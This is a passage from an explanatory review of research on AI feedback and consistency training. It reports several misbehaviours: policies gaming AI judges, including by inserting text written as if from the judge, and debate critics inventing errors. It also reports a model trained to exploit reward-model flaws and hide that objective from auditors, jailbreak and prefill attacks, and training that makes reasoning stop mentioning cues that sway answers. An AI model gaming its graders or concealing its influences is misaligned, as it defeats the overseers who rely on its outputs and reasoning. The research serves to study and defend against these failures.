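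This is good evidence for AI feedback because people, not the judge, did the final evaluation. Both kinds of training made responses longer, which may have swayed the evaluators, but both policies beat the starting model even after a correction for length. Training on feedback from a poor judge also helped. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human preferences on summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet people preferred summaries from the policy trained on its feedback to the starting model's 68% of the time.

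Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model and used the judge's score as the reward. The judge rates a response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the average is 7.5 before rescaling. People preferred summaries from the model trained this way to summaries from one trained with a reward model 60% of the time. The same small model was the judge in both cases.

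Their explanation is that a reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge and becomes less accurate during training, because it learns from the starting policy's responses and then has to score very different ones. Having the judge score responses directly avoids both problems. The result favours a shorter distance, but the two runs also differed in how the judge worked, with one comparing pairs and the other grading single responses. The comparison also covers only the finished policies, so it doesn't show whether direct scores would have remained reliable under longer training.

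A developer can also keep a stale reward model and update it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. In each case, a copy of the same model supplied the reward, and a much stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, whose feedback would be scarce. They defined the achievable gain as the improvement from training on the expert's scores alone.

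With a fixed proxy, the policy got 8% of that gain on stories and 39% on research plans before the expert's scores began to fall. Ye and Benton then fine-tuned the proxy every few hundred steps on the expert's written assessments of new responses. This recovered the whole gain on research plans with a tenth of the expert's assessments. On stories, it recovered about 80% with as little as a twentieth of the assessments, or all of it with a third. Putting the expert's guidance into the proxy's instructions required fewer resources but recovered at most about 35% of the gain, which for research plans was no better than the fixed proxy.

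They also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's scores, without the written comments. This proxy had as much training data as the best version for stories, but the policy still over-optimised it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on only the comments did as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both comments and scores. Reducing a judgement to a number before passing it on therefore seems to make it easier to game, which supports the distance hypothesis at the far end of the ordering. The scores-only proxy may also have been easier to game because it doesn't write out any reasoning before giving a score.

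The study has only one or two runs per method. More importantly, the expert whose scores define success is a language model, Claude Opus 4.1. A policy that recovers 100% of the gain may have learned to write better stories, or it may have learned what that model overrates. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs repeat a few forms, and Ye and Benton had to choose the cut-off point by hand.

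### Debate as a remedy for gaming

Mathematics avoids this difficulty because each final answer is either right or wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, trained a policy on competition-style problems without using the correct answers in the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had previously had only supervised fine-tuning. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

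In the baseline, the judge reads the problem and the policy's solution, but not the policy's hidden reasoning, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample eight verdicts per solution, and the reward is the fraction that are positive.

They measure gaming as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The formula is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

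MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1 and a judge that guesses has an MCC of 0. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy gets 70 of 100 problems right and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61 and the average reward is 0.72. Later, the policy still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 69 of those and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen to 0.96, while the MCC has dropped to 0.20.

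That is roughly what happened in the baseline, except that accuracy also fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily as its rewards rose. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained text written as if it came from another participant in the exchange, such as the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate adds a critic. The same policy model plays both roles under different prompts. Alice writes a solution, and Bob writes a critique of it. The judge then reads both and decides whether Alice's answer is correct. If Alice's reward is r, Bob's is 1 − r, so Bob is rewarded for persuading the judge to reject the solution. Both roles train at the same time.

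| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% | accuracy stays near its peak |
| Correct answers (verifiable reward) | 77.3% | accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only baseline and training on the correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider how stable accuracy stays after the peak more important. A developer without known answers can't locate the peak and has to rely on the last checkpoint, which wasn't good enough with the baseline.

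The comparison is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. A bigger concern is that debate ran at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Her policy may therefore have changed less at each step, which would delay gaming.

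Two observations suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Limiting how far the policy moved didn't raise the peak in the 2022 experiments, but it rose here. Kenton and colleagues also matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other. Both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, yet accuracy held up afterwards. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would be a better test.

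Debate matters for the distance hypothesis because it changes the training signal without changing its distance from the model. The judge still reads only finished text, though more of it, and another player now earns a reward for exposing the judge's mistakes. In the toy example, suppose Bob's critique cut the score of the persuasive wrong answer from 1.0 to 0.5. At β = 0.05, accuracy would rise from 39% to more than 99.9%. If his critiques instead lowered every answer's score by 0.5, accuracy would remain at 39%, because equal errors cancel. The critic therefore helps only if it lowers the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. An experiment that compares an internal signal with a judge that has no critic may credit the internal signal with an advantage that a critic could have provided.

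### The critic can game the judge too

Bob's reward doesn't depend on whether his criticism is fair. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debate training will by default lead the critic to hack the judge. But a short limit keeps Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

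One version of Bob's prompt told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while the other told him to argue against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both. He usefully pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problem, which seldom won him a majority of the votes.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The baseline began gaming the judge sooner. Debate with one critique held up better than the baseline, but less well than it had with the normal judge. Letting Alice reply to Bob raised accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge, although the extra reply had made no difference with that judge. The arguments became worse and less honest. Bob often invented errors and quotations, and Alice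 answered in capitals and bold type. Alice's first solutions still improved, so the training signal had got better.

Some other remedies failed. The policy gamed the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed each solution alone. Asking for numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline. Debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning as the policy changes. This fits Lee and colleagues' point about stale reward models, although the judge in debate stays frozen.

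The critic, Bob, wasn't held back by a lack of knowledge either. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate made the policy's answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model on easier problems, which the model had largely mastered before training, so the set-up may explain the different results. In both studies, adding a critic gave the judge a second opponent. Neither study tested debate on questions of value or taste, where there is often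 no decisive error to point out.

### When a small generalisation gap is bad news

Kenton and colleagues also compared the reward on training problems with the reward on held-out ones. The gap was large after training on correct answers and much smaller after both kinds of training with a judge. A small gap normally means that a model has learned something general and hasn't just memorised its training data.

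The skill that generalizes here may be persuasion. A judge tends to have the same weaknesses from one problem to the next, whereas learning to solve a geometry problem may not help with one in number theory. The researchers offer this as an intuitive explanation and are still investigating. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the gap between training problems and new ones widened sharply for correct answers but only slightly for the judge's scores. A developer who uses the same judge to check a policy on new prompts will therefore see high scores whether or not the policy is gaming the judge. A small number of prompts on which gaming works could be enough to teach the policy to do it everywhere.

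A policy would generalise more strongly if it exploited an error that training never rewarded. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model that does this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 flaws of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that described these flaws as real. This alone didn't make the model exploit them. They then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the 52.

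The model also began to exploit the five held-out flaws. When a news article in the prompt described a new flaw, the model sometimes exploited that one too, and it did so more often than it followed a similar preference attributed to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Besides learning 47 separate habits, the model had become more likely to do whatever it had read that reward models score highly.

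Models that weren't trained on the synthetic documents showed far less of this behaviour, so the generalisation depended on information about the flaws. The documents were artificial and the training was designed to produce the result, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. But published research describes real judges' weaknesses, including their preference for long answers, and later models' training data may include it.

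Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide its objective, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into interpretable features. The autoencoder led the researcher to the synthetic documents, which an ordinary semantic search could also have found. Another team succeeded in ten researcher-hours without interpretability tools. Reading the model's activations helped, and no one had trained the model against such readings, but access to the training data seems to have mattered more.

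### What preference labels can carry besides quality

A judge can also change a policy in ways that have nothing to do with the quality of its answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to continue lists of numbers, and it wrote five lists for each prompt. The judge was a second copy, instructed that it loved a certain animal. The researchers labelled the list whose probability rose most under this instruction as preferred, and the one whose probability rose least or fell as rejected. They then trained the neutral model on these pairs, which contained only numbers.

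As a check, they trained another model with the labels swapped, then asked both models 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. With DPO, the normally trained model gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the swapped one did on 82% of the questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 52% is about chance. A second round of training strengthened the effect with supervised fine-tuning but generally weakened it with DPO.

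Each comparison provides only one bit, so even the most distant signals can carry a preference that no one would notice by reading the responses. But the researchers computed those bits from the judge's log-probabilities, which ordinary AI feedback often doesn't use. When they asked the judge which of two lists it preferred, in a preliminary test with the same instructed judge, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so any effect was in the wrong direction. A judge with the preference trained into its weights did better on lions and pandas, but still not on cats. The policy and the judge were copies of the same model, and the researchers didn't test whether a preference passes between different models. For now, these results are weaker evidence against AI judges than the over-optimisation experiments.

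### Training on a strong model's answers instead

A model good enough to judge answers can often write them too. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed that popular pipelines first fine-tuned a model on answers by GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 for feedback. The gain from the feedback might therefore come just from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5.

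The experiments used several open models and the same set of prompts. For most models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, further training with feedback from GPT-4 raised win rates on a standard test of instruction following by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, without any feedback, worked as well or better for every model. Adding GPT-4's feedback after that brought little further improvement. Experiments with Claude gave similar results.

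The same model provided the feedback and compared the final answers, which should have favoured training on feedback. That makes the success of plain imitation more impressive, but it also means we can't tell from the study whether answers were better or merely scored higher with that judge. Sharma and colleagues caution against extending the result to human feedback, since people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

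The teacher's ability still limits imitation, as in the toy example. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy's accuracy rose well above the judge's, which probably wouldn't have happened if the policy had copied the judge's solutions.

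## Experiments that compare matching the model's text with matching its activations

Replacing an AI judge with a strong model's answers changes several things at once, including where the signal comes from and whether training maximises or matches it. Consistency training allows a cleaner comparison. The model supplies its own target, and the developer can keep the prompts and desired behaviour the same while choosing whether to match the model's text or its activations. Both methods match a target, so they don't differ in whether training has a stopping point.

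### Two ways to copy a clean answer

James Chua and colleagues introduced BCT in 2024 to make models' reasoning less susceptible to biasing cues. The target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, and the loss covers every token of that answer, including any reasoning before the conclusion. BCT samples its targets once, before training, whereas on-policy consistency training uses text the model writes as it learns.

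Training a model on its own answers helps preserve its accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When it was trained on its own answers instead, its accuracy was 89.1%.

ACT uses the same pairs of prompts but no answers. It compares the current model's residual stream on the wrapped prompt with the initial model's on the clean one. In full, the loss is

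average over t and l of ‖ h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − sg( h_init,t,l(clean) ) ‖²

where t is a token position, l a layer and θ the current weights. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that the training algorithm treats the clean activations as constants. If they could move too, training could lower the loss by making the clean activations more like the wrapped ones. A model that deferred to an imaginary user on every question would then be perfectly consistent. Since the clean activations come from the initial weights, which don't change, the stop-gradient only makes explicit that the target is fixed.

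The position t ranges only over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Every prompt ends with the same end marker, so at least one token always matches. When the cue comes at the end of the prompt, the two prompts may share little more than that marker, though Irpan and colleagues found that ACT still reduced jailbreaks of this kind.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods differ in which tokens they train on as well as in how deep in the network the loss is computed. BCT applies its loss to the reply, while ACT applies it to the end of the prompt.

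### Transplanting activations

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether identical activations would stop sycophancy at all. They used activation patching, which overwrites the activations in one run of a model with those recorded in another. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, on clean prompts and inserted them while it processed the wrapped prompts. This simulates a model with zero activation loss without changing the weights.

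Without patching, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. Patching one layer raised this to 65%, and patching all layers raised it to 86%. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the user's opinion while writing the reply, a stage they did not patch.

After training with ACT, the same model avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, an improvement about two fifths as large as the one from patching every layer. A loss that never gets close to zero could also explain this gap, so it need not be a sign of gaming.

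### Sycophancy and jailbreaks in five models

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's hidden reasoning switched off. For sycophancy, they took the training questions from three sets of science and reasoning problems and tested the models on MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play, to get the model to comply with something it would normally refuse. The researchers kept only training examples where the model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The jailbreak figures below are for ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests.

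| Model | Sycophancy avoided: untrained | BCT | ACT | Jailbreaks that succeed: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

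On sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues call the result a tie. ACT was about two points ahead on the Gemma 2 models, but on Gemini, the strongest of the five, its gain was within the margin of error and only BCT clearly helped. On jailbreaks, BCT did better with every model on both sets of attacks. On the second set, WildguardTest, BCT cut Gemini's attack success rate from 47.2% to 8.4%, while ACT cut it to 24.0%. The researchers had expected ACT to be either too hard to train or much more effective than BCT, and they say they were wrong.

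BCT's advantage came with more refusals of harmless requests. Before training, Gemini answered 98.1% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful. It answered 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT. Greater caution doesn't explain all of BCT's advantage, though. With Gemma 3 27B, BCT let through 11.0% of ClearHarm attacks and ACT 56.3%, while the two versions answered 89.4% and 100% of the same harmless requests. The set had only 105 requests. The judge, another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided only whether the model had refused, not how good its answer was. On a sample of difficult cases, the researchers agreed with the judge 91% of the time about harmful compliance and 79% of the time about refusals.

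The difference in token positions could explain why the methods tied on one task and not on the other. A multiple-choice answer ends in a single letter, but a reply to a jailbreak can be several paragraphs long, and in ACT later tokens can still draw on the jailbreak text. However, a reply's first few words often determine whether it is a refusal, and the last matched token strongly influences those words. Applying an activation loss to the reply as well would help test whether token positions explain the difference in results.

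BCT and ACT also changed Gemma 3 4B differently when Irpan and colleagues trained it against sycophancy. BCT lowered the BCT loss, but the distance between clean and wrapped activations grew. ACT kept those activations close together but barely reduced the BCT loss. So a model can learn to give its clean answer while its activations move further from those that originally produced that answer. Training Gemini on both losses worked no better against jailbreaks than BCT alone, perhaps because the ACT loss had a very small weight.

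The study also included DPO. The preferred response in each pair was the model's own answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its answer to the wrapped prompt. DPO gave the best sycophancy result on the smallest model, 72.0%, and lowered Gemini's score from 86.0% to 73.0%. Because no AI judge compared the responses, these results don't show how feedback from a judge would have done on the same prompts.

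### Feed-forward states and attention patterns

Gautam and colleagues added two places, besides the residual stream, where a developer can compare two runs of a network. One is the attention weights. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. Attention consistency training (AttCT) treats these weights as a probability distribution and penalises the difference between the clean and wrapped versions, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and has an upper bound. AttCT aims to stop the cue from changing where the model attends.

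MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the vectors inside the feed-forward blocks, also known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs. Its loss is

average over layers and tokens of 1 − cos( h(wrapped), h(clean) )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so their lengths don't matter. The researchers froze the feed-forward weights and trained small additional matrices in the attention layers. The model could therefore lower the loss only by changing what information reached the feed-forward blocks.

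In the sycophancy tests, AttCT cut the rate of biased answers on held-out questions to 1.9% of its original level, averaged over five open models. MLPCT cut it to 19%, and both did much better than BCT. ACT did best on MMLU questions. AttCT did best against jailbreaks, but the difference between it and ACT was within the margin of error.

That last result conflicts with the one from Irpan and colleagues. Both teams trained Gemma 3 27B on jailbreaks with BCT and tested it on ClearHarm requests. The attack success rate fell from 76.4% to 11.0% for Irpan and colleagues but rose from 49% to 51% for Gautam and colleagues. The different starting points suggest the attacks weren't the same, and the teams also updated different sets of weights. Whether matching text or matching activations works better against jailbreaks seems to depend on details like these.

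The formula used to measure disagreement can matter as much as the place where it is measured. In tests on Gemma 3 4B with vectors taken from the same place each time, MLPCT reduced biased answers by 87% with cosine distance, 69% with squared distance and 33% with squared distance between vectors scaled to the same length. If an experiment finds that one place works better than another, the reason may therefore be only that the chosen formula suited that place better.

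Success on one kind of sycophancy also didn't carry over to another. AttCT removed 99% of Gemma 3 4B's bias on MMLU, but the trained model still gave the sycophantic answer to 77% of questions in an Anthropic benchmark. Gautam and colleagues report that no current consistency method works on that benchmark.

### When the failure lies outside the matched tokens

Gautam and colleagues also tried the four methods on failures that don't come from a single misleading sentence. In one, the prompt contains a series of harmless biographical facts about a person, and the model begins to answer as that person. They trained a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters on facts about Hitler, with its normal behaviour as the target, and tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures. A judge scored its answers to two moral questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better. These are the averages with 32 facts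 in the prompt:

| Training | Harmful personas adopted | Moral score, harmful personas | Moral score, harmless personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 96 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 60 |

MLPCT stopped the model from adopting Hitler's persona, but it also made the model's answers worse when the biographical facts described a harmless figure such as Marie Curie. The researchers conclude that the model lost its ability to engage constructively with biographical context. The score was exactly 60 for all twenty harmless figures, which suggests that the model gave much the same reply each time. BCT wasn't entirely selective either, because the model also stopped adopting harmless personas.

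In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the attacker's words. All three internal losses are therefore zero or close to it, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. BCT eliminated the additional compliance that these attacks caused, but the version used here trained on target text only through a small added loss on example refusals. Otherwise, it trained the new model, at every position in the attacker's words, towards the output probabilities that the original model gives at the start of its reply. A developer could try the same thing with activations, so the result depends more on measuring at the right tokens than on measuring at the output.

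In the last comparison, a user keeps rejecting the model's answers, and Gemma's replies sound increasingly distressed over twenty turns. BCT lowered a judge's average frustration score on maths puzzles from 4.50 out of 10 to 0.54, while all three internal methods made the problem worse. The target replies for BCT came from the original model, and the researchers had edited their tone. There is no obvious way to make the same correction to activations. The BCT-trained model was also much easier to jailbreak, with the success rate on ClearHarm rising from 49% to 87%, apparently because it had learned to stay composed and keep helping even when a request was dangerous.

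In a post about the study, Gautam and colleagues recommend matching activations when a cue surrounds the request and every matched token has a clean counterpart. They recommend matching outputs when the failure develops during the reply. This advice depends on whether a usable target exists at the relevant tokens, which can't be inferred from the number of steps between the model and the signal.

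Gautam and colleagues also looked at what training had changed inside Gemma 3 4B. Training with each of the three internal methods reduced the losses of the other two. These methods shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in a different direction. Yet cancelling the shift at a single middle layer removed almost the whole effect for all four methods. BCT takes its training signal from the output, but its gradient passes back through every layer, so it can also change the middle of the network. The researchers say they haven't established the full mechanism or shown that it holds for other failures and models.

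### A cue that sways the answer but goes unmentioned

Target text also specifies things the developer may not want to control. A clean prompt contains no user opinion, so the model's answer doesn't mention one. BCT trains the model to reproduce that answer, including any reasoning, when the prompt does contain an opinion. The model can lower this loss by ignoring the opinion or by no longer mentioning it. If it only stops mentioning the opinion, someone who reads its reasoning will miss the opinion's influence.

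Sohaib Imran and colleagues tested for this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), scores only the outcome. It samples 128 responses to each version of a question, checks whether each response picks the option that the cue favours, and calculates the rate for each prompt. A response to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

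r = −( p − p_ref ) · ( T − p )

where p is the rate on the wrapped prompt, p_ref the rate on the clean prompt, and T is 1 if this response picks the favoured option and 0 if it doesn't. If the rates are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. Once the two rates agree, every reward is zero. RMCT is therefore reinforcement learning towards a matched target, and the reward doesn't depend on what the response says about the cue.

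Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested both models on that cue and five others, using very hard multiple-choice questions. On the cue used in training, BCT and RMCT both made the models switch to the option favoured by the cue less often, and BCT had the larger effect. On the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With GPT-OSS, only RMCT significantly reduced switching on average, mainly because BCT made the model more susceptible to a cue that spans two turns of conversation.

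The researchers measured concealment by checking whether responses mentioned the cue, using only questions where adding it had switched the answer to the favoured option. BCT made both models mention the cue substantially less often, both for the trained cue and on average for the other five. RMCT significantly reduced mentions in only one case, GPT-OSS on the trained cue. Across the other five cues, GPT-OSS's average rate of mentions rose after RMCT. In a control run that applied BCT to pairs of clean prompts, mentions stayed near their original level, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop.

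This is a problem for a simple version of the distance hypothesis. Computing an RMCT reward requires sampling a response, extracting its answer, classifying it and averaging many such results. Target text involves fewer steps, yet BCT produced more gaming as the report defines it, meaning a better match to the clean answer without the independence from the cue that the match should represent. Both signals are matched targets, so that property doesn't explain the difference. The difference seems to arise because BCT's target includes the wording of the reasoning, so a response earns credit for omitting the cue, while RMCT doesn't constrain the wording. However, the two methods also use different training algorithms, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the signal.

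Chance may explain some of the drop in mentions on the trained cue. On very hard questions, a model may change its answer from one sample to the next at random, in which case it has no influence from the cue to report. If training removes most of the switches that the cue causes, a larger share of the remaining ones will be random, and mentions will fall even if the model conceals nothing. This explanation fits the GPT-OSS results on the other cues less well, because BCT left the average number of switches there about the same and mentions still fell.

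The experiments covered only two small models and multiple-choice questions. The researchers counted even indirect references to the cue as mentions, so a monitor that didn't know what to look for would probably notice fewer. They argue that ACT should have the same weakness as BCT because it also trains the model to process both prompts alike, but they didn't train a model with ACT. RMCT needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but each question took much more computation because RMCT used 128 responses per prompt. Rewarding only outcomes also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, since reasoning that looks safe can become more common if it tends to precede the rewarded answers.

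### Matching a flawed self

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when this assumption may not hold. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 misaligned models, each with one of four flaws. One group exploited loopholes in tests and grading schemes. A second had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as risky financial advice, leads to broader misbehaviour. A third relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and a fourth agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

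The researchers then applied seven consistency methods. In five, the model generates its own training text, for example by choosing the answer it is most confident in or by revising a draft. The other two are BCT and ACT, with 20 runs for each flaw. The table shows the average change in the rate of the flawed behaviour, in percentage points.

| Flaw | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
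| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading patterns | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Both methods worked well against the first two flaws. But sycophancy decreased in only 2 of the 20 ACT runs and 7 of the 20 BCT runs, and the BCT result is compatible with chance. The results for misleading patterns weren't statistically significant for either method. ACT's training signal is closer to the model's computation, but this gave no protection against a bad target, and on sycophancy ACT did more harm on average than BCT.

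Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results to the state of the models before training. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary assistants, which usually answer clean questions honestly, so training for consistency spread good behaviour. The deliberately sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to clean questions too. This may not be the full explanation, because the clean prompt in Africa and Mani's example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and it's hard to see what a sycophantic answer to that would be.

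The experiments also suggest that consistency weakens brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied greatly between prompts. When two models of different sizes generated training text for the same prompts, their outputs diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

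Part of the improvement may not come from consistency. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. This lowered reward hacking by 7 points on average and barely changed sycophancy, whereas self-revision raised sycophancy by 8 points. Training on the model's own answers can't explain ACT's much larger effect on reward hacking, because ACT doesn't train on generated text.

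When a separate reward model chose which of the model's answers to train on, reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell as before, but sycophancy still rose. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, and decreases it if they are less often misaligned. In most of their measurements, scores and misalignment were almost unrelated, so they think the general shift towards a new kind of text mattered more than which answers the methods selected.

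The danger may be smaller for models that have already had ordinary safety training. With the text-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base versions of Llama but hardly changed in the versions tuned to follow instructions. The flaws were artificial, and language models did much of the scoring. The study also didn't cover deliberate deception, which Africa and Mani expect to be one of the coherent flaws.

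Irpan and colleagues avoided bad targets by keeping only training prompts on which the model already behaved well. This requires a person or another model to decide which answers to clean prompts are acceptable. Consistency training doesn't use a judge in its loss, but what the model learns to match still depends on a judgement of its text.

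## Experiments with signals computed from output probabilities

A model's output probabilities lie between its activations and its text, and researchers have turned them into training signals in two ways. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. The other approach has no teacher and rewards a model for being confident in what it writes, or for giving the same answer across several attempts. In experiments, the second approach has failed much more reliably than distillation, which suggests that distance from the model alone does not determine how easily a model can game a signal.

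### On-policy distillation, token by token

Suppose again that a user likes answer A, which is 5, and asks what 2 + 2 is. The student reads this wrapped prompt and samples the reply "I agree: A". The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, writes nothing. It processes the clean prompt followed by the student's reply, and its output gives a probability for each token the student chose. With invented figures:

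| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(student / teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 40% | 10% | 1.39 |
| agree | 80% | 30% | 0.98 |
| : | 90% | 95% | −0.05 |
| A | 97% | 60% | 0.48 |

The last column is the training signal. Each token's reward is the negative of its value in that column, so the update makes "I" less likely as an opening and the colon very slightly more likely.

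The column adds up to 2.8, the logarithm of the ratio between the student's probability for the whole reply (28%) and the teacher's (1.7%). The total can be negative for a single reply, but its average over the student's replies can't be, because that average is the reverse KL divergence. The average is zero only when the student answers the wrapped prompt exactly as the teacher answers the clean one.

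In this example, the wrong letter receives a smaller penalty than the words before it. On the clean prompt alone, the teacher would assign A a probability of only 5%, but after "I agree:" it predicts that agreement will follow. Some implementations therefore also add part of the later penalties to each token's own penalty. If that share is multiplied by 0.9 for each token further ahead, the penalty for "I" rises from 1.39 to about 2.6.

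### A model as its own teacher

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to the problems that BCT and ACT address. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their prompts. The paper compares OPCT with BCT.

For sycophancy, they trained three open models on 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions and tested them on 6,000 new pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the user's wrong answer. Models sometimes choose that answer on the clean question, which leaves out the user's suggestion, so the last three columns subtract that rate. All figures are percentages.

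| Model | Wrong answer chosen: untrained | BCT | OPCT | Increase due to the cue: untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The headline result of 8.1% against 11.2% understates the difference between the methods. OPCT removed about three quarters of the cue's influence, while BCT removed a little over two fifths.

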